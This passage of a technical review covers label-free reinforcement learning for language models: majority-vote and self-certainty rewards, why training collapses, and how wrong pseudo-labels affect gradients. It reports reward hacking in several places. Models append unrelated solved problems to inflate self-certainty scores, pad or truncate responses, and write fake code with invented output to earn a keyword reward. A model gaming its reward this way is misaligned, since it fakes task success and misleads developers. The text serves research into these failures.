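where $p$ is the average grade of the model's answers to the question. The term $4p(1-p)$ is 1 when the model gets a question right half the time and 0.36 when it gets it right nine times out of ten. A filter on vote share does the opposite and prefers the question that the model can already answer. COSE can favour both confidence and difficulty because $c_V$ measures confidence that the question is sound, which can be high even when the model rarely solves it.

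A filter can strongly favour easy material. In the first round of Prasad and colleagues' experiments, about 5,300 of the 6,700 training questions in GSM8K supplied a pair, but only about 600 of the 6,700 in MATH did. The researchers made up the shortfall with 1,200 model-written problems, which had to pass the same filter. The strictest threshold left too little data, and the trained model scored only 0.3 percentage points higher on MATH than the untrained one.

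At the better threshold, losing hard questions lowered accuracy less than one might expect from these numbers. When Prasad and colleagues used the correct answers to build the pairs, about 2,700 of the MATH questions yielded a pair in the first round, more than four times as many as with filtered votes. After two rounds, the model trained on those pairs answered 20.3% of the test problems correctly, compared with 19.7% for the model trained on filtered votes.

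## Rewarding the majority answer or the most certain one

A filter uses confidence to choose the data before each round of training. Several newer methods use it at every step, as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model answers a question several times, each response gets a reward for agreeing with the others or for being certain, and the update makes high-reward responses more likely. The updated model answers the next questions, so the confidence used to set the rewards changes during training. These methods need no answer key. Short runs can produce large gains, but in long runs accuracy tends to fall, sometimes to nearly zero.

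### Majority rewards

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the test questions themselves without seeing their answers. The model writes 64 responses to a question, and a program extracts the final answer from each. The most common answer, $\hat a$, becomes the pseudo-label, and the reward for a response $y$ is

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer in } y \text{ is } \hat a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

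Half of the responses then go into a GRPO update. If the majority answer has a share $p$ of those responses, GRPO normalises the majority responses' reward of 1 to $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and the other responses' reward of 0 to $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. With five votes out of eight, these values are 0.77 and −1.29. With eight out of eight, every reward equals the average, and the question gives no training signal. So when an overconfident model repeats the same mistake in every sample, TTRL neither strengthens the mistake through that question nor corrects it.

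Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model on each test. This table gives the accuracy of single answers before and after training for three of the models. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 12.9%, 40.2% | 46.7%, 83.4% | 29.1%, 27.7% |
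| Llama 3.1 8B (tuned) | 4.6%, 10.0% | 48.6%, 63.7% | 30.8%, 34.1% |
| Qwen3 8B (tuned) | 26.9%, 46.7% | 82.3%, 89.3% | 48.1%, 53.0% |

All three models gained least on the science questions, where earlier evidence also showed that samples often agree on a wrong answer.

Some of the improvement in mathematics probably comes from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty, so a lack of mathematical ability is unlikely to explain its failures on the easiest ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, out of a maximum of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of them in an average of 624 tokens. At the hardest level, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to the model's lack of relevant knowledge.

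TTRL can still take a model beyond its own majority vote. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote over 1,024 samples was right 50.8% of the time before TTRL training, while its single answers were right 68.1% of the time afterward. They label this an AIME result, but the 68.1% matches the score in *TTRL* for AMC, a different competition. Unlike a method that fixes its pseudo-labels at the start, TTRL takes a new vote at every step, so what the model learns from some questions can improve its votes on others.

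### Certainty rewards

Voting requires answers that a program can compare, whereas certainty rewards can also score free text because they need only the model's token probabilities. In the formulas below, the response has $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution at that position, and $V$ is the vocabulary size.

| Reward | Method | Formula |
|---|---|---|
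| Self-certainty | Intuitor | $-\frac{1}{TV}\sum_t\sum_j \log\bigl(V\,p_t(j)\bigr)$ |
| Negative token entropy | EM-RL, RENT | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\sum_j p_t(j)\log p_t(j)$ |
| Average log-probability | EM-RL | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\log p_t(y_t)$ |
| Probability | RLSC | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ |

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which uses self-certainty as the reward in GRPO. This version of self-certainty averages over the whole vocabulary and subtracts $\log V$, so an even distribution scores zero. The concentrated split in the earlier four-token example scores 2.08.

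Intuitor raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, on MATH-500 from 54.4% to 61.2%. Rewarding the majority answer and rewarding correct answers each raised it to 63.6%. On programming problems, which the models had not trained on, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the other two rewards slightly lowered it. Zhao and colleagues also found that self-certainty rose with Intuitor but separated right from wrong answers better than it did after GRPO with rewards for correct answers. Higher confidence therefore did not worsen ranking across questions over a run of this length.

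Entropy minimisation rewards a model for spreading its probability less widely. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes three versions by Agarwal and colleagues (2025). EM-FT reduces entropy by fine-tuning the model on its own outputs, EM-RL uses entropy as a reward (the table lists its two alternative forms), and EM-INF adjusts the token scores while the model is answering, without changing its weights. RENT, the method in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), also rewards low token entropy. It improved tuned models from several families, and certainty correlated with accuracy most strongly in the last few tokens of a response.

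Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, derived RLSC from majority voting. A vote rewards agreement, and the probability that two independent samples are identical is

$$F = \sum_y p(y)^2$$

With two possible responses at 0.6 and 0.4, $F$ is 0.52, and it reaches 1 only when one response has all the probability. This measures agreement between whole responses, so two different derivations of the same answer count as a disagreement. To increase $F$, RLSC weights each sampled response by its own probability, with this loss:

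$$-\sum_y \bigl(p_{\text{old}}(y) + \alpha\bigr)\log p_\theta(y)$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model's probability before the update and $\alpha$ is a small constant, such as 0.1, which Li, Skripkin and colleagues found helpful. The smoothed method gives nearly all long responses about the same weight, because the constant is much larger than their probability. If each token in a 300-token response has a probability of 0.98, the whole response has a probability of 0.002 and a weight of 0.102, while a response with almost no probability has a weight of 0.1.

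Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH-500 after 10 or 20 steps of RLSC. Li, Skripkin and colleagues write that the original model often failed to function properly in their tests, so this gain too may be partly due to format. They also trained on AIME 2024, so the increase from 13.3% to 26.7% on that test, or four more correct answers out of 30, was on training problems.

### Why these rewards concentrate probability

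He and colleagues show how a majority reward strengthens whatever answer the model already favours. Their derivation begins with the formula given earlier for the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$. Responses with the majority answer have a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the formula multiplies the probability of the majority responses by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the majority answer has a share $p$, a full update changes it to

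$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

The pattern is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of $p$ to $1-p$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Every full update multiplies the odds by the same factor. For $\beta = 1$, the factor is about 2.72.

| Starting share | After one update | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

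Suppose that preference tuning has raised the share of the most common answer from 0.40 to 0.70. This makes the odds of that answer 3.5 times higher, a head start of about one and a quarter updates. With or without preference tuning, the model ends up giving that answer almost every time, whether it is right or wrong. Overconfidence of this kind gets the model there sooner, but tuning changes the end point only if it makes a different answer the most common.

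The derivation also implies that the probability of every response that reaches the majority answer rises by the same factor, so sound and faulty reasoning for that answer keep their original proportions.

He et al. extend the argument to other rewards. With average log-probability as the reward, a full update raises each response's probability to the power $1 + 1/(\beta T)$ and rescales. Among responses of equal length, this shifts probability towards the most likely ones, much as lowering the sampling temperature would, though the resulting distributions generally differ. They only sketch the general argument, which does not cover self-certainty because an unlikely response can also have sharply concentrated token distributions.

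### What the proof assumes

The theorem in He and colleagues' main text needs stronger assumptions than it states. It assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises at every step, and concludes that the share converges to 1, with the remaining gap shrinking by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ at each step. But a share can keep rising without approaching 1. For example, the sequence 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575, ..., in which each increase is half the previous one, never exceeds 0.60.

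The proof in the appendix assumes instead that each real update covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the distance that a full update would cover. This is enough for the share to converge to 1. If the fraction is exactly $\eta$, the remaining gap eventually shrinks at each step by a factor of

$$1 - \eta\,\bigl(1 - e^{-1/\beta}\bigr)$$

For $\beta = 1$, a full update ($\eta = 1$) shrinks the gap to 37% of its size, while an update that goes a tenth of the way shrinks it only to 94%. The stated rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$ therefore holds only for full updates, and only when the share is already close to 1. The first update in the table, which raises the share from 0.40 to 0.64, leaves 59% of the gap. The appendix wrongly applies the final rate to earlier steps too, but its conclusion still holds because a full update closes a larger proportion of the gap as the share rises.

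The derivation also measures the penalty from the current model and resets it at every step, whereas the usual penalty is measured from the original model, which stays fixed. With a fixed starting point, the odds can grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ only once, so with $\beta = 1$ a share of 0.40 would stop at 0.64. This limit makes little difference with the penalties that developers use. Intuitor's default of $\beta = 0.005$ allows the odds to grow by a factor of $e^{200}$. To keep a share of 0.40 from passing 0.80, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.56, more than 100 times Intuitor's default.

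He and colleagues tested the prediction on four problems, training on each one separately with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer never changed on any of them, and its share rose from 7–15% to 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps. Ordinary training uses far fewer samples, so chance can decide a vote. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the less common answer wins outright in 17% of votes with eight samples and about 4% with 64.

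*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* makes training more cautious on questions where the result of the vote depends heavily on which answers are sampled. Its method matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. It doesn't try to correct the model's most common answer when that answer is wrong, because a developer generally can't identify those cases without outside information.

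### Early gains and later collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority rewards on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, the model did as well on three competition tests as a copy trained with the correct answers, and sometimes better. Then its accuracy fell, while the majority reward kept rising because its answers agreed with one another more often.

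To find out whether poor settings were to blame, the researchers varied four of them, one at a time.

| Setting | Result with majority rewards |
|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 and 0.8 were unstable; 1.2 stayed stable for longer but peaked lower; 1.0 was the best compromise |
| Questions per update | With 1, collapse within 20 steps; 64 was the most stable |
| Penalty of 0.005 | Delayed collapse by about 40 steps |
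| Samples per question | With 32, collapse within 180 steps; with 16, within 220; 8 or fewer lasted a full pass through the data |

The number of questions per update matters because the model computes rewards for 64 questions at a time. If it then updates on them one by one, it is soon training on votes from an older version of itself. Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data.

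He and colleagues conclude that the decline may be a fundamental limit rather than an engineering problem. Their results make bad settings an unlikely explanation, but their test of the penalty was weak. Under the formula, a penalty of 0.005 allows almost complete concentration on one answer, so its failure to prevent collapse was expected. A penalty strong enough to stop the concentration would also prevent much of the early gain. Weak penalties can still help in other ways. After Intuitor training, Zhao and colleagues' model solved 8.1% of programming problems without a penalty and 15.3% with a penalty of 0.005.

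It is also surprising that collapse came sooner with more samples, since larger votes are more reliable. The formula for a full update doesn't include the number of samples, so it can't explain this. One possible reason is that accidental winners are less common in large votes, so fewer updates lower the probability of the answer that is becoming dominant.

Concentration on the original majority answers can't explain the whole collapse. If the model came to give only its original majority answer to each question, its accuracy would settle at the original model's majority-vote accuracy, which is usually higher than the accuracy of its single answers. But He and colleagues count a model as collapsed when fewer than 1% of its rewards are right, and seven models met that threshold within 200 steps under deliberately aggressive settings. Rewards can be this inaccurate only if almost every response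 gives the majority answer and that answer is almost always wrong. The original majority answers were very unlikely to be wrong that often, so many of them must have changed during training, contrary to the theorem's main assumption.

This is probably because all the questions share one set of weights. A model can make its responses agree by solving the problems or by giving an answer that has little to do with the question. The claim that overconfidence affects only speed therefore applies to a question in isolation. In a large run, when the model collapses also depends on the starting model.

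The majority reward keeps rising during the decline, so a developer needs at least a small set of questions with known answers to know when to stop. Many published successes may come from runs that ended early enough to avoid the decline. Zhao and colleagues' main results come from one pass through 7,500 problems, which takes about 59 steps, and RLSC training ran for at most 20 steps.

### How the five rewards fail

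The five rewards damage a model in different ways. He et al. tuned each one separately and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k. Performance declined slowly with majority rewards and self-certainty, and did not collapse within one pass. The probability reward made responses too short. Token entropy and average log-probability led the model to fill its responses with repeated text.

We can explain the difference between short and repetitive responses by adding five easily predicted tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, to the earlier answer, whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5.

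| Response | Probability | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three tokens | 0.36 | −0.34 |
| The same with five added tokens | 0.34 | −0.13 |

The added tokens lower the probability reward, because each one multiplies it by a factor below 1, but they raise the average. Whether or not the answer is right, training on the probability reward makes responses shorter and training on the average encourages padding.

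Zhao and colleagues had seen the same failures in other models. With an entropy reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up repeating a single character, whatever the prompt. Rewarding the total log-probability quickly shortened responses, and rewarding the average log-probability made them too long.

Self-certainty lasts longer, but models can exploit it as well. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues scored responses with a frozen copy of the original model instead of the model in training. After about 100 steps, the model in training had learned to raise its score by appending a different, already solved problem to its answers, and its accuracy collapsed. They saw no sign of exploitation when the current model scored the responses. Their larger models needed further changes. Qwen2.5-7B already tended to solve the given problem and then go on to an unrelated one, and training made this worse until they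 simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and took more samples.

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) examines whether rewarding average self-certainty can produce lasting gains, and proposes an alternative to the average. Its method ranks the tokens in each response by certainty, compares responses at several ranks, and turns the comparisons into a reward of 0 or 1. This reduces how much very predictable tokens can raise the score of a whole response.

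### Training on one problem at a time

He and colleagues tested how these rewards affect individual answers by training a fresh copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 100 steps on each of 25 random problems from MATH-500. They used average log-probability as the reward and drew eight samples per step. They then checked whether the model's most probable answer had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

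The model's most probable answer changed in only three of the 25 runs, from wrong to right in two and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already had. In the two runs that corrected a mistake, the highest-reward response was usually right, even though the most probable answer was wrong at the start. In the run that went from right to wrong, the highest-reward response alternated between right and wrong.

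These runs fit the earlier point that a certainty reward depends on how a model's confidence ranks its responses to the same question, rather than on how high that confidence is. Preference tuning is therefore most dangerous for certainty rewards when it makes a model more confident in its wrong responses to a question than in its right ones.

### Why small datasets are safer

In experiments by He and colleagues, training collapsed only on the larger datasets. They trained the same base model on between 32 and 16,384 problems from DAPO-17k. Every run had 600 steps of 32 problems each, so problems in the smaller sets were repeated more often. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the comparison with three random selections of problems, every run with 512 collapsed and none with 32 did.

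Repetition alone can't be the cause, because the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest. He et al. suggest that a small dataset makes the model memorise particular answers without changing its general behaviour. In support of this, the KL divergence from the original model after 600 steps was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

GRPO's normalisation is another possible explanation, because it leaves no training signal when all the samples for a question agree. With 32 questions, the samples soon agreed on almost all of them, so the updates would have largely stopped. A large dataset keeps supplying questions on which the samples disagree, so the weights keep changing. He and colleagues did not separate this effect from memorisation.

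Test-time training usually involves small datasets, which helps explain why TTRL works. He and colleagues' model reached a stable level when trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, and it improved on both AMC and AIME. It even improved on those tests after training on 32 problems chosen because nearly all their majority answers were wrong. MATH-500 is close in size to the 512-problem set on which He and colleagues' runs collapsed, but Zuo and colleagues went through MATH-500 only ten times, compared with about 37 times for the larger set. A developer who wants to use TTRL on a large collection of questions can't count on the same stability.

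### Ways to reduce the damage

Several methods change which votes count. EMPO, from *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), groups responses by meaning and rewards each response according to the size of its group. It leaves out questions on which responses vary very widely. It also leaves out those on which they hardly vary, since the model may be confidently wrong about them. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only when agreement is strong, and trains the model to avoid answers that are probably wrong.

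Requiring strong agreement removes weak majorities but keeps the mistakes that an overconfident model repeats in every sample. Leaving out questions with very strong agreement removes those mistakes, along with many correct answers.

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority vote reduces dozens of responses to one answer and discards the rest of the distribution. It proves that the resulting reward can't contain more information about correctness than the responses do. This is true of any reward computed from the responses alone, so the proof doesn't show that using the rest of the distribution would help. When most samples give the same wrong answer, the full distribution may contain little evidence against it.

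Outside evidence can correct such errors. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes in every round, and uses tools to check answers so that a verified one can replace the popular one. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DE-Venus*, built a training framework that includes TTRL, Intuitor and entropy rewards and lets developers combine them with known answers. Some versions that used only 10% of the labels did better than training with all of them.

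He and colleagues also tried having the model check its own work on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles, using the model's own verdict of "true" or "false" as the reward. Reward accuracy fell around step 200, as the models began to exploit the checker, but then recovered and stayed above 50%. The share of correct solutions kept rising, and both models did much better than with average log-probability as the reward.

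## Why wrong majority labels can still improve a model

Majority rewards often work at first even when most of the pseudo-labels are wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of TTRL training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. A wrong response still gets the correct reward of zero unless it matches the majority answer. If none of eight responses is right and the most common answer has two votes, six of the eight rewards are correct.

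The other two rewards favour a wrong answer, and on that question alone they can only strengthen it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* takes this question-by-question view, but it proves only an upper bound on the trained model's error, and trained models often do better. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, collected published comparisons in which majority rewards recovered between 55% and 111% of the accuracy gain from training on correct answers. They argue that the harm depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whether the errors push the model's weights in the same direction.

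### One question in a batch

For each question, GRPO uses the rewards to compute a gradient, the small weight change that would most raise the probability of the rewarded responses relative to the others. It then adds up the gradients of all the questions in a batch and applies the sum to the shared weights. Wilson and colleagues estimate that in batches of 64 or more, a question's own gradient causes less than 1% of the change in the model's responses to that question.

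In the first batch of 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 had a wrong majority answer but at least one right response. By a first-order estimate, the update from majority labels still made right answers more likely on 82% of these 76 questions. This increase came mainly from the rest of the batch, which had about ten times as much effect as the question's own wrong label.

To compare majority labels with true ones, Wilson and colleagues stored the gradient of every response and computed what the update would be under each set of rewards. They measured agreement by the cosine between two updates, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Even two updates from true labels agree only partly when they come from different questions, so the researchers corrected for this sampling noise:

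$$c = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

Here $X$ is the cosine between a majority-label update on half the questions and a true-label update on the other half. $Y$ is the cosine between two true-label updates on separate halves, and $Z$ is the same for two majority-label updates. The corrected figure, $c$, estimates the agreement in a very large batch.

| Model | True against true ($Y$) | Majority against true ($X$) | Corrected alignment (95% interval) |
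|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 (0.97–1.02) |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 (0.94–1.07) |

A true cosine can't exceed 1, but these estimates can because of sampling error. On all five models, majority labels gave an update in the same direction as true labels did, as far as can be determined from the data.

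### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues split the majority-label update into a part along the true-label update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{majority}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp$$

The shrinkage, $\beta$, is the fraction of the true-label update that is lost by training on majority labels. It acts much like a lower learning rate, unless $\beta$ exceeds 1, which reverses the update. The misdirection, $R$, is the size of $E_\perp$ relative to the true-label update. Misdirection moves the model in a direction that training on the true labels would not.

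Whether misdirection survives in a large batch depends on how gradients add up. Let $\rho$ be the average cosine between pairs of gradients from different questions. If $\rho$ is zero, the sum of $B$ gradients grows only as $\sqrt{B}$, because they mostly cancel. If the gradients share a direction, however weakly, the sum eventually grows as $B$. For a batch in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, this gives

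$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

where $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ are the typical size and average cosine of the true-label gradients, and $s_e$ and $\rho_e$ are the same for the misdirecting parts of the errors. Suppose that half the labels are wrong, that errors and true gradients are equally large, and that $\rho_g$ is 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured.

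| Questions in the batch | Misdirection, unrelated errors ($\rho_e = 0$) | Misdirection, shared errors ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The effect of unrelated errors shrinks as the batch grows, but the effect of shared errors levels off at 0.50 when 50% of the labels are wrong. If 10% were wrong, the last column would level off at 0.10.

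On Qwen3-4B-Base, the true-label gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The gradients from errors in the majority labels had average cosine similarities of 0.0004 and 0.0002 on the same two groups, no higher than those from random rewards.

These measurements leave out questions on which all 16 responses earned the same true reward, since true labels produce no update there. That removed 92 of the 256 questions in the first batch, and the paper's other counts imply that all 16 responses were wrong on nearly all of them. Majority labels often still produce an update on these questions. Adding them back raised the misdirection in that batch from 0.43 to 0.75 but left the corrected alignment at 0.985, which differs from 1 by less than the margin of error. Even these errors were mostly unrelated to one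 another, though an ordinary-sized batch contained far more of them than the main figures suggest.

### Flipping labels at random and by a rule

To separate the number of errors from their pattern, Wilson and colleagues corrupted true rewards in two ways. In the first, they flipped each reward with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the response. A reward of $r$ then becomes, on average,

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon$$

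GRPO subtracts the average reward, which removes the constant $\varepsilon$. If 20% of the rewards flip at random, the expected update keeps its direction but is only 60% as large. The second version flipped the same fraction using one rule for every question, taking the reward from the longest right responses and giving it to the shortest wrong ones. The responses, from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, were the same throughout.

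| Reward | Wrong rewards | Alignment with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
| Flips by length | 10% | 0.77 |
| Flips by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority answer | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Answer with the most self-certainty | 23% | 0.98 |
| Answer of a randomly chosen response | 19% | 0.96 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor), adjusted for length | n/a | 0.97 |
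| Score from a reward model | n/a | 0.98 |

The same number of errors can thus leave the direction intact or almost destroy it. Rewards based on self-certainty fall slightly but measurably short of full alignment because they favour confident answers on every question. Length can make this much worse. On Qwen2.5-7B, adjusting for length raised the alignment of Intuitor's reward from 0.54 to 0.96.

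Shared errors don't always do serious damage. The reward model's errors had an average cosine of 0.054, higher than the 0.043 for the 20% length flips, yet its alignment was 0.98, compared with 0.29 for the flips. The damage also depends on the direction and size of the errors' combined push, and a push roughly in line with the true-label update does little harm. A developer who found that a reward's errors resembled one another would still need some true labels to learn whether they were harmful.

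*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) supports the distinction with full training runs. They trained two models on arithmetic for up to 500 steps with deliberately faulty rewards. Moderate random errors only slowed learning. When they also rewarded any response containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. When they rewarded "Certainly" instead, accuracy leveled off well below normal but did not collapse, because the model put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning.

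### What matters in a tuned model

For training on a tuned model's confidence, these results make confidence that varies with a response's style more worrying than confidence that is too high overall. GRPO cancels any excess confidence that is the same on every response. If the model wrongly prefers one answer to one question, the error mostly affects that question, and a large batch dilutes it. But if the model is more certain whenever a response is short, neatly formatted or assertive, a certainty reward pushes the weights the same way on every question.

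Preference tuning could easily create such habits, because one reward model scores the responses to every question. Leng and colleagues found that reward models give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, whether the responses are good or bad. Majority voting is less vulnerable because it compares only final answers, though a tendency to choose option C or to answer "1" would still be a shared error.

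There is little direct evidence on tuned models, since only two of the five models in the table are tuned, both from the Llama family. Their intervals for majority labels are too wide to rule out a shortfall of 6% to 8%, and self-certainty fell further short on them than on the Qwen models. All the questions were mathematical, so they did not cover popular misconceptions, where Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to do worse.

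### True labels still finish ahead

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 26 steps with majority labels and again with true labels, using the same questions in the same order. The errors in the majority labels were still unrelated at the two later checkpoints they examined. By step 20, the misdirection had fallen from 0.43 to 0.24, and the update contained 98% of the true-label component.

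The two runs nevertheless produced different models. On MATH-500, which neither run trained on, the accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority labels and 26.2 with true labels. The accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with true labels. Training on majority labels mainly taught the model to give its most common answer more often, while training on true labels also made that answer correct more often.

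Training on majority labels corrected some of the model's wrong majority answers. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, 13 of the 66 wrong majorities (about 20%) had become right by step 20, compared with 7% when the researchers only drew a different set of samples. Only 3 of the 68 right majorities became wrong. The model never trained on these problems, so the corrections must have come from what it learned on others.

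The advantage of true labels is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run. At step 10, two runs with majority labels got 54% and 55% of the hardest problems right by majority vote, while two with true labels got 59% and 60%. Wilson and colleagues describe the variation between runs as comparable to this gap, but in these majority-vote results, runs with the same type of label differed by only about one point.

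Majority labels also have to come from the current model. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the model's responses with the frozen base model's majority answers. These old labels were right on 33% of the questions, compared with 35% for the current model's labels, but they delivered only 63% of the true-label update, compared with 98%. One likely reason is that the model's answers had changed, so fewer of its responses matched an old label. This is a disadvantage for methods that choose pseudo-labels once and train on them for a long time.

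### When errors stop cancelling

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained for much longer and found that wrong labels caused training to collapse. They ran majority training on three Qwen3 base models and the tuned Phi-4-mini-instruct for two passes through DAPO-17k, or about 540 steps of 64 questions. The Qwen models' accuracy rose and then fell sharply, and their pseudo-labels became less accurate before the fall. Training stayed stable when the researchers used the answer key to remove every question whose majority answer was wrong. If wrong labels cancelled out, removing them should have made little difference.

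Wang and colleagues' smaller batches may be part of the explanation. They updated the Qwen models on 32 questions at a time, while Wilson and colleagues used 128. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the direction shared by true-label gradients outweighs the question-specific part only in batches of more than about 37 to 66 questions. But the question-specific parts can also average out over many small updates, and doubling the batch to 512 questions did not clearly improve Wilson and colleagues' results.

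The length of training probably matters more. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors that Wilson and colleagues measured at different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward. The accumulated error therefore grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors had been unrelated. By the same arithmetic as for batches, this similarity becomes important after about 33 steps (1/0.030), which is beyond the end of their run.

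That amount of similarity would still not be enough to cause a collapse, which requires the errors to become more alike as training goes on. True-label gradients at different steps had an average cosine of 0.400, so they accumulate much faster than the errors. If these figures stayed constant and the error at each step was 24% to 43% as large as the true-label update, the accumulated error would settle at roughly 7% to 12% of the accumulated signal.

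In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority rewards until it answered "1" to nearly every question. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions for which "1" was correct, while the reward rose almost to its maximum.

In their explanation, some of the weights that set each answer's probability are shared across all questions. If "1" wins slightly more votes than other answers, training raises its probability everywhere. It then wins on more questions, including some where another answer used to be the most common. Once every response is "1", the model's previously unrelated mistakes have become the same mistake, and GRPO can't correct it because all the rewards are equal.

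Ye and colleagues prevented this collapse by still using votes as rewards but training only on the reasoning before the final answer, not on the answer's tokens. The model then stayed stable, and the collapse returned when they removed this change from their method. Giving the answer tokens a quarter of their usual weight was also safe, but giving them three quarters led to a rapid collapse.

The results of the short and long runs are therefore compatible. Training on majority labels can move a model in nearly the right direction for the first few dozen steps and later reinforce its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues' result shows that a long run needs monitoring even if its early updates point in nearly the right direction. It doesn't show that the early errors were harmful in themselves, because removing wrong labels with an answer key also stops the later reinforcement.

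### Buying true labels for selected questions

An answer key for every question would defeat the purpose of majority rewards, so Wang and colleagues looked for the questions on which a true label would help most. They compare GRPO's normalised rewards under the true label, $A$, with those under the majority label, $\tilde A$, and call the distance between them the corrective advantage gap:

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde A \rVert_2$$

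In one of the paper's examples, two of eight responses give the most common answer, 3, and one gives the right answer, 6. The majority label assigns 1.73 to each of the two wrong responses and −0.58 to the right one, while the true label would assign them −0.38 and 2.65. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of eight values is 4.41, out of a possible 5.66. When the majority answer is right, the distance is zero, so the true label would add nothing.

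Computing the gap requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, relies on two small classifiers that take as input the model's internal activations, the lengths of the responses and the distribution of votes. The first predicts whether the majority is right. CARE keeps the majority labels that this classifier rates most likely to be right, for 10% to 25% of the mathematics questions, and gives them less weight when the prediction is less certain. The second classifier estimates the gap for the remaining questions, and CARE obtains true labels where the estimate is highest, for up to 20% of all questions. It discards the other questions. CARE updates both classifiers with each new batch of true labels.

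| Average accuracy on six mathematics tests | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true labels, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
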